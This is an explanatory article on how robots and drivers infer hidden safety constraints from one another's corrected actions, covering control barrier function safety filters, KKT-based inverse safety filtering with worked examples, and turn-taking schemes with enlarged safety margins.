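# How agents signal and infer safety constraints through their actions

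## How an action can reveal a constraint

Robots, cars and people that share a space often have different information about its dangers. When one of them swerves, brakes or holds back, another can sometimes infer the danger or limit that caused the move and respect it too, without receiving a message. Researchers in control theory, game theory and machine learning study this kind of inference, partly to build teams of machines that move safely together and partly to understand what drivers reveal by how they drive.

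*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple running example in which two robots carry a piece of furniture. Both know where it has to go, but only one knows about an obstacle in the way. As they approach the obstacle, that robot steers aside. Its partner can calculate what the first robot would have done on an open floor, so the difference between the expected move and the actual one is evidence of an obstacle and of where it lies.

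The demonstrating agent is the robot that acts on its own knowledge, and the learning agent is the robot that watches and infers constraints from those actions. A constraint is private while only some of the agents know it, and public when all of them do. In a team of two, a private constraint therefore becomes public when the learning agent infers it correctly.

### Constraints, costs and safe sets

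A constraint is a condition that an agent must never violate, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle. A cost is something the agent prefers to keep low but will trade against other things it wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a collision penalty of −100, which an agent may still choose to incur if it expects more reward elsewhere. If the route through the obstacle saves it 120 points, colliding leaves it 20 points ahead. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) likewise warns that penalties can "soften" a limit and let violations through. The paper also favors learning constraints because costs tend to change with the task, while safety constraints often stay the same, so a robot can reuse a constraint it learned on an earlier task.

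In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a reward signal, "constraint" often has a looser meaning. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025), for instance, limits the expected total of a cost over time. An agent can stay within this limit on average and still occasionally hit something.

An agent that obeys a constraint now may be unable to keep obeying it. For example, a fast car one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but may have no way left to avoid it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state the rules permit, from the safe set, which contains only states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system inside the safe set from then on. In the paper's computed example of a model car on a race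 track, the safe set shrinks inward from the track's edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A well-designed agent therefore reacts before it reaches the limit, which gives an observer time to use that reaction.

### The safety filter

The nominal action is the one an agent would take if the constraint in question did not exist. A safety filter is a procedure that changes the nominal action as little as possible so that the agent respects the constraint. Nguyen and colleagues write it as an optimization problem:

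u_safe = the action u that minimizes ½‖u − u_nom‖²,
subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

Here u_nom is the nominal action, and the first line measures how far the agent departs from it. The second line is the discrete-time barrier condition. The function h is a control barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast h may fall. For a circular obstacle, h can be the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius of the region the agent must avoid. With γ = 0.2, h can lose at most a fifth of its value in one step, so it never drops below zero and an agent that starts safe stays safe. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that this holds only if the agent applies an action that satisfies the condition at every time step.

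Suppose a robot moves 0.8 m per step straight towards the centre of an obstacle whose forbidden radius is 1 m. At a distance of 5 m, h is 25 − 1 = 24. With γ = 0.2, the next value must be at least 19.2, which means a distance of at least 4.49 m, so the filter shortens the step from 0.8 m to about 0.51 m. It begins to shorten steps at about 7.7 m. With γ = 1, the next position only has to lie outside the forbidden circle, so the robot takes full steps until it is less than 1.8 m from the centre.

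*Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) describes the same weakness in planners that use a plain distance constraint: the robot doesn't react to an obstacle until it is close. Planning further ahead helps but requires more computation. A small γ also makes the robot react earlier, but if γ is too small, there may be no action that satisfies both the barrier condition and the limits of the motors. If γ is too large, the condition may never affect the plan, and an observer then sees no sign of it in the robot's actions.

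Wang and colleagues describe a different kind of filter, a switching design that leaves the nominal action alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then hands control to a fallback policy. It intervenes as rarely as possible, but it can make a robot jerk back and forth at the edge. A watching partner also learns less about the constraint from it, because the robot's behavior changes late and the change reflects the fallback policy more than the action the robot had planned.

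### What the correction contains

A constraint is active when it currently changes what the agent does. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations and inequalities that describe the solution of a constrained optimization problem, make this precise. They assign each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint affects the solution.

For the safety filter, the conditions require that the chosen action obey the constraint and that the multiplier not be negative, since a safety limit can only push the agent away from danger. If the constraint has room to spare, its multiplier must be zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes a constraint with slack as exerting no "force" on the solution. The remaining condition, stationarity, requires the pull back towards the nominal action to exactly offset the push of the constraint. The correction therefore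 points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and the multiplier determines its length.

An observer who knows both the nominal and the corrected action can work backwards to infer the constraint, which is the idea of inverse safety filtering. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), every local optimum of a smooth problem satisfies the KKT conditions, provided that the problem meets a regularity condition (roughly, that the active constraints do not duplicate one another). The converse, that any point satisfying the conditions is a global optimum, holds for convex problems, which do not include avoiding a circular obstacle. The observer does not need the converse if it assumes that the other agent has already found its optimum.

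If the nominal action lands exactly on the limit, the constraint holds with equality but its multiplier is zero. The agent then moves just as it would have without the constraint, so the observer learns nothing from that step.

A constraint is identifiable if the observations contain enough information to determine it. Even a visible correction may not provide enough. In the example above, an obstacle of radius 1 m centred 5 m ahead shortened the robot's step to 0.51 m. An obstacle of radius 2 m centred about 5.55 m ahead would have shortened it by the same amount. An observer who knows neither the radius nor the centre cannot tell the two obstacles apart from this one step, though knowing the radius would be enough to locate the centre.

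### Inference under uncertainty

The learning robot knows what its partner was trying to do and how its partner's filter works. A driver who sees the car ahead brake knows neither, and so must weigh a hidden danger against other explanations. The driver can compare them using Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a cause after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the observation if that cause is present.

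Suppose that a parked van hides a pedestrian on 10% of occasions, and that a driver with a clear view brakes 80% of the time if there is a pedestrian and 10% of the time if there is not. In 1,000 such situations there are 100 with a pedestrian, and the driver brakes in 80 of them. In the 900 without one, the driver brakes in 90. Braking therefore occurs 170 times, and a pedestrian is present in 80 of those:

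P(pedestrian | braking) = 80 / 170 ≈ 47%

One touch of the brakes has raised the probability of a pedestrian from 10% to about 47%, so it is still slightly more likely that nobody is there. An observer who treated the pedestrian as a fact would often infer a constraint that does not exist (a false inference, or what Nguyen and colleagues call a ghost). Most of the doubt comes from the chance that the driver braked needlessly. If the driver braked without cause only 1% of the time, the same observation would raise the probability to about 90%. With the original figures, not braking lowers the probability to about 2.4%.

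*Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) applies the same rule to a person and a robot who carry an object past obstacles. The robot updates the probability that they will pass each obstacle on the left or on the right, using the velocities that the two give the object.

An agent is often reacting partly to its observer. A car may slow down because of a pedestrian, or because of the car that is watching it. Game theory models this mutual dependence with the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans from which no agent can gain by changing its own plan alone. When two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, it is an equilibrium for the first to go and the second to wait, since the waiting driver would gain nothing by driving into the other car. The reverse is also an equilibrium, so assuming that drivers are rational is not enough to predict who will wait.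 An inverse game is the problem of inferring agents' unknown costs or constraints from their observed interaction, usually by assuming that they were playing an equilibrium.

### Informing by accident and on purpose

The furniture robot steers aside to avoid a collision, and whatever its partner learns from this is a by-product, because the filter's formula doesn't reward the robot for being understood. An agent can also choose an action in order to inform. *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a merging driver who accelerates harder than necessary so that others can anticipate the merge. In the paper's model, the informed agent minimizes a weighted sum of the cost of its own task and the gap between its actual aims and what the others believe them to be. Even when the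 second weight is zero, the agent may still shape the others' beliefs if doing so lowers the cost of its own task.

Deliberate signalling usually makes an agent perform its task less well. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (Chen and Gunduz, 2025) studies a controller that steers a noisy linear system while encoding a message in its steering. When both sides can observe the system perfectly, the scheme that conveys the most information adds a separate signal to the best control input, and the larger that signal is, the worse the control becomes. A purely protective swerve involves no such sacrifice, but its timing and form suit the agent rather than the observer.

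Authors disagree on whether both cases count as "implicit communication". *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) quotes a definition that limits the term to information an agent does not convey deliberately, which would exclude the merging driver. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports that others call communication implicit if it is ambiguous, so that its meaning depends on context. Some machine-learning papers use the term differently. Du and colleagues apply it to features that agents pass to one another through a graph neural network. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2026) applies it to messages that agents exchange only in training, after which each acts on its own observations. Here, implicit communication means information that passes through actions in the shared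 environment, with no message sent, whether or not the agent intended to inform anyone.

### Why do without messages

A robot that knows of an obstacle could transmit the obstacle's coordinates, and this is often the better solution where a good link exists. But wireless links have limited bandwidth, cost money and add delay, as *Resilient robot teams* (2022) notes, and they can fail. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such problems in a simulated traffic junction where agents coordinated by message. With unrestricted communication, the agents succeeded almost every time. A cap on bandwidth cut their performance by about 10 to 30%, and an attacker who corrupted the messages cut it by about 60%. This toy example was chosen to motivate a method that needs no messages, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about real fleets. Implicit communication also has a shorter range than radio,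 because other agents must be able to see the action.

*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications on learning agents, found that implicit signals, which agents send through their actions, are often ambiguous. It also found that methods relying on these signals often perform worse than methods with explicit messages, because the same action has to serve the task and carry the information. But the gap can be small. In the simulated table-carrying task of *Learning from My Partner's Actions* (2019), robots that learned about obstacles from each other's movements performed almost as well as robots that sent each other the location and shape of the nearest obstacle.

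Four kinds of evidence help show how far an observer can trust such inferences. Mathematical proofs establish when the observer must infer the right constraint, given certain assumptions about the other agent. Trials with simulated and physical robot teams show how well the methods work with sensors, motors and several simultaneous constraints. In experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning, researchers can check whether agents learn to use one another's behaviour without being programmed to. The fourth kind is data on human drivers, who follow no known filter. Some researchers use these drivers as sensors for hazards that a car cannot see.

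## Recovering a constraint from a single corrected action

Inverse safety filtering can work from one time step in which a filter has changed an agent's action. The learning agent calculates which obstacle would make the filter produce exactly the observed action. When the obstacle is the only active constraint, Nguyen and colleagues have a formula for its position. When the robots must also stay a set distance apart, as when carrying furniture, the formula is not enough, so they use an iterative solver with a weaker guarantee.

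### The direction of the correction

Let s be the demonstrating robot's position at the start of the step, s′ its position at the end, and θ the unknown position of the obstacle's centre. The correction, Δu = u_safe − u_nom, is the filtered action minus the nominal one. The matrix B describes how a change in the action changes s′. If the action is a displacement, B is the identity matrix. The furniture robots choose an acceleration a, which shifts them by ½aΔt² over a step of duration Δt, so for them B is ½Δt² times the identity.

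For a circular obstacle, the stationarity condition is

Δu = 2λ Bᵀ(s′ − θ)

where λ is the constraint's multiplier. The vector s′ − θ runs from the obstacle's centre to the robot's new position. Since λ is positive whenever the obstacle has changed the action, the correction points along this vector, directly away from the obstacle. The observer can turn this round. If it starts at s′ and goes in the direction opposite to the correction, it must at some point reach the obstacle's centre. For a robot that can accelerate more easily in one direction than in another, B is not a multiple of the identity, and the observer first has to undo its effect. It can do so if B is invertible.

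Writing d for the unit vector that points from the obstacle to s′, the observer now has

θ = s′ − t·d, with t > 0

and only the distance t is missing. The length of the correction cannot supply it, because that length depends on the product of λ and t, and the observer does not know λ. A near obstacle with a large multiplier and a distant one with a small multiplier would account for it equally well.

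### The distance to the obstacle

The barrier condition supplies the second equation. Because the constraint is active, the barrier function has fallen by exactly as much as the filter allows:

‖s′ − θ‖² − r² = (1 − γ)(‖s − θ‖² − r²)

Let e = s − s′, which is the robot's step in reverse. Then s′ − θ equals t·d, and s − θ equals e + t·d. Substituting these and collecting the terms in t gives a quadratic equation:

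γt² − 2(1 − γ)(e·d)t − [(1 − γ)‖e‖² + γr²] = 0

The coefficient of t² is positive and the constant term is negative. The product of the two roots is the constant term divided by the leading coefficient, so it is negative too, which means that one root is positive and the other negative. A negative t would put the obstacle on the side towards which the correction pushed the robot, which cannot happen with a positive multiplier. That leaves one answer:

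t = [p + √(p² + γq)] / γ, where p = (1 − γ)(e·d) and q = (1 − γ)‖e‖² + γr²

Nguyen and colleagues prove this for elliptical obstacles as well, using a matrix that stretches distances along the ellipse's axes.

Geometry also shows why the answer is unique. Without the direction of the correction, the barrier equation confines the obstacle's centre to a circle. The direction then confines the centre to a ray from the robot's new position. That position always lies inside the circle, so the ray crosses the circle exactly once.

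### A worked example

Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line and intends to step forward 0.5 m. It moves to 0.28 m instead. The obstacle's forbidden radius is 1 m and γ is 0.2. The correction points backwards, so the obstacle is ahead. The reversed step e also points backwards, which makes e·d equal to 0.28. The quadratic equation becomes

0.2t² − 0.448t − 0.263 = 0

and its positive root is t ≈ 2.72. The obstacle's centre is therefore at 0.28 + 2.72 = 3.0 m. As a check, the barrier function was 3² − 1 = 8 at the start of the step and about 6.4 at the end, which is 80% of 8.

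The negative root, about −0.48, corresponds to an obstacle centre at −0.2 m. An obstacle there would satisfy the barrier equation, but the robot would already have been inside the obstacle's forbidden region.

The calculation used the intended step of 0.5 m only to find the direction of the correction. If the robot had intended to move 0.8 m, the filter would still have stopped it at 0.28 m. The multiplier would have been larger, but the observer would have inferred the same obstacle. An observer can therefore misjudge its partner's intended speed and still locate the obstacle correctly, as long as it has the direction of the correction right.

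### How errors affect the result

The table shows what happens in the same example when the observer has one quantity wrong. The true obstacle extends from 2 m to 4 m.

| Observer's error | Inferred centre (m) | Inferred near edge (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Assumes γ = 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Assumes γ = 0.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Assumes a radius of 1.5 m | 3.35 | 1.85 |
| Assumes a radius of 0.5 m | 2.75 | 2.25 |
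| Measures the new position as 0.30 m | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Measures the new position as 0.26 m | 2.83 | 1.83 |

The decay rate γ matters most. An observer that assumes 0.3 expects its partner to react late, so it takes the shortened step as a sign of something close and is too cautious on the approach. Assuming 0.1 is more dangerous, because the observer then puts the near edge at 4.6 m, past the far edge of the real obstacle, and would treat the whole obstacle as open floor.

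An error of 2 cm in the robot's new position shifts the inferred obstacle by about 17 cm. The error is magnified this much because γ is small. The same 2 cm would shift the obstacle by about 6 cm with γ = 0.5, and by only 2 cm with γ = 1. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the barrier condition makes constraints easier to identify. It does make a robot react earlier and more often, but each early reaction gives a less precise estimate of the obstacle's position than a late one would.

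An error in the correction's direction shifts the inferred centre further when the obstacle is more distant. In the example, turning the correction by 10 degrees shifts the inferred centre by about 0.47 m; for an obstacle 10 m away, the shift would be about 1.7 m. Because the correction in the example is only 0.22 m long, the observer would make a 10-degree error by mispredicting the nominal step by 4 cm to one side. The same mistake would turn a 5 cm correction by almost 40 degrees.

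Corrections are also hard to infer when a robot controls its acceleration and the observer sees only its position. With steps of 0.1 s, changing the acceleration by 0.2 m/s² moves the robot by 1 mm in one step, so an observer could mistake a 1 mm measurement error for a correction of 0.2 m/s². The hardware trials of Nguyen and colleagues did not have this problem because each robot observed the other's filtered action directly.

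### Matching the action instead

An observer could also find the obstacle by trial and error. It would guess a position, run its own copy of the filter, compare the result with the action it saw, and adjust the guess. *System Identification for Safe Controllers using Inverse Optimization* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2021) describes this approach for a related problem, where the observer knows the obstacles but not the robot's goal. The approach is slow because every guess requires solving the filter's optimization problem again. The paper compares it with a method that measures how far the observed actions violate the KKT conditions. For unknown goals, this method turns the search into a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

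When the obstacle is unknown, matching the action can also fail if the search starts too far away. In the worked example, an obstacle more than about 4.95 m ahead would not have affected the robot's intended step of 0.5 m. Every guess beyond that point predicts the same uncorrected step, so a search that starts there has no indication of which way to go. Using the KKT conditions avoids this problem because it assumes that some obstacle was active. This probably helps explain why, in a simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, action matching found the obstacle only when the first guess was close to it.

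### What the observer must already know

The formula recovers a single position from one observation because the observer already knows the nominal action, the dynamics, the shape and radius of the constraint, and γ. The observer must also be right that the other agent uses this kind of filter and has solved it properly. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, the discrete-time filter is generally a nonconvex problem, unlike its continuous-time counterpart for many common systems. A robot's software may therefore find only a locally optimal solution, such as passing an obstacle on the longer side. The formula still works for these solutions, but if the software stops before it reaches even a local optimum, the stationarity equation does not hold and the formula puts the obstacle in the wrong place.

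In a team of identical robots, most of this knowledge comes from the design. The robots in *Inverse Safety Filtering* share a goal and plan in the same way, so each robot can work out what another would have done. An engineer sets γ and can give its value to every robot.

Outside such a team, γ is hard to guess. Zeng and colleagues simulated a robot passing the same obstacle with different values of γ. Its closest approach was 1.48 at γ = 0.1, 0.79 at γ = 0.2 and 0.11 at γ = 0.5, so a robot that keeps its distance could have a low γ or be avoiding a large obstacle. Zeng and colleagues describe choosing γ automatically as an open problem, and note that a value that works at one moment may later leave the robot with no permissible action. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) lets γ change by using a barrier condition with a separate decay rate for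 each time step. An observer of such a robot could not rely on a value of γ inferred earlier.

The observer also needs to know the nominal action, which is hardest to infer while constraints are correcting it. *Parameter Identification for Multirobot Systems Using Optimization-based Controllers* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2020) analyses when an observer who knows the constraints can infer a robot's goal. While no constraint is active, the robot's motion reveals the goal. With one active constraint, the robot can still choose how to move along the boundary, and the observer can recover the goal if the direction to the obstacle changes over time. Two independent active constraints completely determine the robot's velocity in the plane, so the goal no longer affects its motion. In one simulation, two standard estimators failed to find the goal while two obstacles were active and began to converge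 at about 1.8 seconds, when neither was active. An observer who does not know its partner's goal should therefore try to infer it while the partner is in open space, before it reaches the obstacle that the observer wants to locate.

Grover, Liu and Sycara, in *Simultaneously learning safety margins and task parameters of multirobot systems*, call it unrealistic to assume that an observer knows the safety margins. They estimated the safety distance, the goal and γ together from many observations. Averaged over five simulations in a 5 m by 5 m area, the error in the safety distance was less than 1 mm for three of the five robots, but 17 cm and 46 cm for the other two. The 17 cm average has a standard deviation of 37 cm, which would result from one error of 83 cm and four near zero. So the method seems to either work very well or fail badly, and an observer may not be able to tell which has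 happened. Even this observer had an advantage over the furniture robot, because the obstacles were the other robots and it could see where they were.

### When one action is enough

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a more general theorem about identifiability, which covers barrier functions of other shapes. Suppose that the unknown parameter θ consists of k numbers. According to the theorem, a single observation identifies θ locally, meaning that no other value close to it would have produced the same action, if three conditions hold:

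- the constraint is active, with λ > 0
- the rank of B is at least k, so that the agent's action can move it in at least k independent directions
- the matrix of mixed derivatives ∂²h/∂s∂θ has rank at least k, so that every change in θ changes the direction or strength of the constraint's push

If the constraint is inactive, the observer has an inequality instead of an equation. If the robot in the worked example had intended to move 0.28 m and had done so, the observer could conclude that the robot knows of no obstacle of radius 1 m whose centre lies within 1.6 m of a point 1.4 m ahead. This is useful, but it only rules out a region and does not give an obstacle's position. The algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues does not use this information, because it runs the inference only when the filtered action differs from the nominal one.

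The condition on B fails for a robot on a rail, which can speed up and slow down but cannot swerve. Its corrections always point along the rail, even if the obstacle is off to one side. A robot that slows to 0.28 m as before could be reacting to an obstacle 3 m straight ahead, or to one 2.5 m ahead and 1.17 m to the left. The obstacle could be at any point ahead of the robot on the circle from the geometric argument.

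The condition on the barrier function fails if θ includes both the obstacle's centre and its radius, because changing the radius does not change the direction in which the obstacle pushes. But the theorem's conditions are sufficient, not necessary. If the observer knows the centre but not the radius, the mixed derivative is zero and the theorem does not apply, yet the barrier equation still determines the radius. In the worked example, an observer who knew the centre was at 3 m could calculate that the radius was 1 m.

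The general theorem also needs another condition. The proof uses the stationarity equation to express θ in terms of λ, then uses the barrier equation to determine λ, which works only if the barrier equation changes with λ. For example, a straight wall through the origin can be described by the barrier function h = θ·s, where θ is a vector perpendicular to the wall. Doubling θ describes the same wall and produces the same actions, so no observation can distinguish θ from 2θ, even though all three of the theorem's conditions can hold. This ambiguity is harmless because both values forbid the same positions, but the theorem as stated does not exclude harmful ambiguities.

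This difficulty does not arise for circular and elliptical obstacles of known size. Their mixed derivative is a constant, invertible matrix, and the quadratic equation has exactly one positive root. If the constraint is active and the robot can move in every direction, the inferred obstacle position is unique across the whole space, not just in its neighbourhood.

### When a formation constraint is active too

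Two robots that carry a table must keep roughly the same distance from each other. Nguyen and colleagues express this as a formation constraint with a lower and an upper limit on the distance, of which at most one can be active at a time. When a robot reaches one of these limits while avoiding an obstacle, its correction is the sum of two pushes:

Δu = λ∇h + ν∇g

Here ∇h is the direction in which the obstacle's barrier function rises fastest, ∇g is the corresponding direction for the active formation limit, and ν is the formation constraint's multiplier. The observer can see both robots, so it knows ∇g, but it does not know how much of the correction to attribute to the formation constraint.

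In the plane, there are now four unknowns (two coordinates for the obstacle, λ and ν) but only three equations (two from stationarity and one from the barrier condition). The formation limit provides another equation, but it contains only the robots' positions, which the observer already knows. One degree of freedom remains, so the possible obstacle positions form a curve.

Suppose the robot from the worked example is carrying a table with a partner, who walks beside it on the left at the maximum permitted distance. An obstacle is 2.6 m ahead and 1.06 m to the left. On its own, the robot would slow down and veer right, but the table prevents it from veering, so it continues straight and only slows from 0.5 m to 0.28 m. An observer who attributes the whole correction to the obstacle would, as before, place the obstacle 3 m straight ahead. That is about 1.1 m from its true position, which is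 more than the obstacle's radius.

Researchers have met the same difficulty in related problems. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) explains that an observer can often remove surplus unknowns by setting the multipliers of inactive constraints to zero, but this does not help here because both constraints are active. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), which infers preferences from decisions made under capacity limits, warns against inverting the KKT conditions separately for each period, even where the unknown is locally identifiable, because each period adds new unknown multipliers.

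Combining time steps could resolve the ambiguity. Two corrected steps caused by the same obstacle would give six equations for six unknowns: the obstacle's two coordinates and two multipliers per step. Each step places the obstacle somewhere on a circle, and two different circles meet in at most two points. Methods that work with whole trajectories take advantage of this, but *Inverse Safety Filtering* bases its inference on only the most recent step.

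### What the Newton solver converges to

To choose among the possible obstacles, Nguyen and colleagues add a preference for staying close to an initial guess. Let x contain all the unknowns, let F(x) be the amounts by which they violate the three equations, and let x₀ be the guess. The solver looks for the x that minimizes

½‖F(x)‖² + (μ/2)‖x − x₀‖²

where μ is a positive number that sets the strength of the preference. The first term penalizes misfit and the second penalizes distance from the guess. This is called regularization. The minimum lies where the gradient is zero:

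π(x) = JᵀF(x) + μ(x − x₀) = 0

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. The solver uses Newton's method, which approximates π by a linear function, jumps to the point where that function is zero, and repeats. A line search shortens any jump that does not reduce π enough.

By the convergence theorem, π tends to zero as the iterations continue if μ is greater than M·F_max. M is a bound on the second derivatives of F, and F_max is the largest total misfit among all points that score no worse than the initial guess. The proof is sound because a μ this large makes the matrix that Newton's method inverts positive definite throughout the relevant region, so the method cannot get stuck.

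Nguyen and colleagues say the theorem gives conditions under which the method "converges to the true constraint parameter". But it proves only that the method approaches a stationary point of the regularized problem, which may not be the true parameter. For example, in a problem with a single unknown, F(x) = x − 3, an initial guess of 1 and μ = 1, the regularized objective has its minimum at 2, halfway between the guess and the true solution of 3. Newton's method reaches 2 in one step and π is then exactly zero, so the theorem's guarantee holds even though the method returns the wrong answer.

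The same is true beyond this example. If x satisfies the original equations, F(x) is zero and π(x) reduces to μ(x − x₀), which is zero only at x₀. The solver can therefore end at an exact solution only if it started at one. A very small μ would bring it close to a solution, but the theorem does not apply with a small μ when the initial guess fits badly. The equations also have a curve of solutions, so one near the guess may not be the real obstacle.

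The recommended initial guess makes matters worse. It is the position given by the single-obstacle formula, which attributes nothing to the formation constraint. With the matching λ and ν = 0, this guess satisfies all three equations exactly, whatever the data. Both terms of the objective are then zero, their minimum, so the solver stops where it started. In the example with the table, it would return an obstacle 3 m straight ahead and leave the 1.1 m error unchanged.

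The solver does move when it starts from a different point. In a simulation with both constraints active, Nguyen and colleagues started it from positions scattered around the learning agent, and it reached the true obstacle from most of them. This is evidence that the approach can work in at least one arrangement of robots and obstacle, but the theorem does not explain why. The formula for a single active constraint uses no initial guess or iteration, so it does not depend on a starting point.

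### Checks against false inferences

A robot that reaches a formation limit changes its action even when no obstacle is nearby. An observer that applied the formula to every correction would add nonexistent obstacles to its map. Nguyen and colleagues use three checks to prevent this.

The observer ignores any correction smaller than a threshold, because a small correction may be only noise, and even a real one gives an unreliable direction, as with the 5 cm correction. The filter's earliest corrections are usually its smallest, so with a high threshold the observer learns of the obstacle later.

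The observer then tests whether the formation constraint could have caused the entire correction. If so, it infers no obstacle. This works well when the formation constraint and an obstacle would push the robot in different directions. But suppose the robots walk in single file and the one in front slows down. It may be waiting for its partner, or there may be an obstacle ahead, and both would push it straight back. If the front robot is at the maximum permitted distance from its partner, the observer will attribute the correction to the formation and miss any obstacle.

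The remaining check compares the inferred position with the obstacles the observer already knows about, so that the observer does not add the same one twice. Noise makes successive estimates of an obstacle's position differ slightly, so the observer has to decide how close two positions must be to count as one obstacle. If the allowed distance is too small, the observer will record one obstacle as a cluster of several, and if it is too large, the observer may mistake a new obstacle for a known one.

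Other limits can also change an action. In trials with several teams, the filter capped the robots' speed, and Nguyen and colleagues ran no inference while the cap was active. This avoids a false inference, but a partner learns nothing from a robot moving at full speed.

The three checks do not catch every error in the predicted nominal action. If an observer expects its partner to move 0.20 m and the partner moves 0.28 m, the partner seems to have hurried away from something behind it. With a radius of 1 m and γ = 0.2, the formula puts the centre of this obstacle at −0.2 m, the same position that the negative root gave in the worked example. The partner would then have started inside the forbidden region, which a working filter does not allow, so the observer could reject the result for that reason alone.

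## Staying safe before the constraint has been learned

An observer can infer an obstacle only after its partner has reacted to it, which may be too late. Suppose two robots walk in single file, 1 m apart, in steps of 0.1 m. Only the rear robot knows of an obstacle ahead, which has a forbidden radius of 0.5 m. With γ = 0.2, the rear robot's filter first shortens a step when that robot is about 1.17 m from the obstacle's centre. By then the front robot is 0.17 m from the centre, inside the forbidden region. Nguyen and colleagues saw this happen in simulations with a plain distance constraint, which makes robots react even later. They address this by having robots take turns acting on private knowledge and giving the robot whose turn it is a larger safety margin.

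### Taking turns

At each time step, one agent is the demonstrating agent and all the others are learning agents. The role rotates through the team, so an agent that knows of an obstacle is not always the one demonstrating. Each time step runs as follows:

1. The agents that were learning at the previous step compare the demonstrating agent's nominal and filtered actions. If the two differ, they infer an obstacle and add it to the ones they know.
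2. The agents compute their nominal actions with a planner that looks several steps ahead but ignores obstacles.
3. The demonstrating agent filters its nominal action, using the formation constraint and the nearest obstacle it knows of, whether private or public.
4. The learning agents filter theirs using only the formation constraint and the nearest public obstacle.
5. All the agents move.

A learning agent therefore ignores its private obstacles until its own turn comes. This is because the formation constraint requires each robot to keep the right distance from its partners. To do that, a robot has to predict where they will be at the end of the step, which it cannot do if they are avoiding obstacles it does not know about. When only one robot acts on private knowledge, that robot can predict all the others. The others still cannot predict its corrections, and the algorithm has no step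 in which they observe its filtered action before choosing their own.

Every agent must also know whose turn it is. If two robots both believed they were demonstrating, each would make moves that the other could not predict. And if an observer mistook a learning agent for the demonstrating one, it might conclude from an uncorrected step that the floor was clear when the agent was ignoring an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues assume that all agents know the roles. A fixed order and synchronized clocks would let agents track the roles without exchanging messages. In *DEC-LOS-RRT* (Tuck, Pant and colleagues, 2022), robots instead bid for a token that entitles the holder to change its path. A robot with an urgent reason to replan can get the token sooner, but the bidding requires a reliable network with negligible delays.

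The agents must also agree on which obstacles are public. If a learning agent dismisses a small correction as noise, its partner may wrongly believe that both now know of the obstacle. *Epistemic Prediction and Planning with Implicit Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams* (2023) uses messages to address a similar problem. Its robots keep shared predictions of one another's movements, and they do not account for a new obstacle in these predictions until the robot that found it has told all its teammates. The demonstrating and learning roles build on *Learning Environment Constraints in Collaborative Robotics* (2021), in which a leader and a follower each store the obstacles they detect.

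### The safety theorem

Let r be the obstacle's forbidden radius, d the intended distance between robots, and ε the amount by which this distance may vary. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues has two main conditions:

- demonstrating agents use an enlarged radius, r + d + ε, in their filters
- every agent starts in formation and outside the enlarged radius of every real obstacle, in a state from which it can stay outside

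The theorem concludes that no agent ever comes closer than r to an obstacle's centre. The proof relies on the triangle inequality. If the demonstrating agent is at least r + d + ε from the centre θ, and a learning agent j is at most d + ε from the demonstrating agent, then

‖s_j − θ‖ ≥ ‖s_demo − θ‖ − ‖s_j − s_demo‖ ≥ (r + d + ε) − (d + ε) = r

The formation constraint keeps partners within d + ε of the demonstrating agent, so when that agent stops short of the obstacle, they can go only that much further. With ε = 0.1 m, the rear robot in the single-file example would keep 1.6 m from the obstacle's centre and shorten its first step at about 2.16 m. The front robot would then be 1.16 m from the centre, with 0.66 m to spare.

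This inequality does not depend on inference. At first, the margin alone protects the learning agents, and it would continue to do so without any inference if the demonstrator always knew of the obstacle. But the agents take turns demonstrating, and they need inference because an agent cannot keep its distance from an obstacle it does not know of.

The margin also affects the inference, because the learning agents must use the enlarged radius in the formula for the obstacle's position. If the rear robot shortened its step at 2 m and the front robot assumed a radius of 0.5 m instead of 1.6 m, the front robot would place the obstacle about 1 m too close to the rear robot.

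### What the margin costs

With r = 0.5 m, d = 1 m and ε = 0.1 m, the demonstrating agent avoids an area about ten times as large as the forbidden region. It can pass between two obstacles only if their centres are at least 3.2 m apart, while a robot that kept only the basic distance of 0.5 m would need 1 m. A team could therefore be unable to use a gap wide enough for its robots to walk through in single file.

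Larger teams need more room. Four robots on a flat floor cannot all be the same distance apart, so the margin has to cover the longest distance between any two. If they stand at the corners of a square with 1 m sides, that distance is the diagonal, 1.41 m. With the same slack, the demonstrating agent must stay about 2 m from an obstacle's centre, and the required gap between obstacle centres grows to 4 m.

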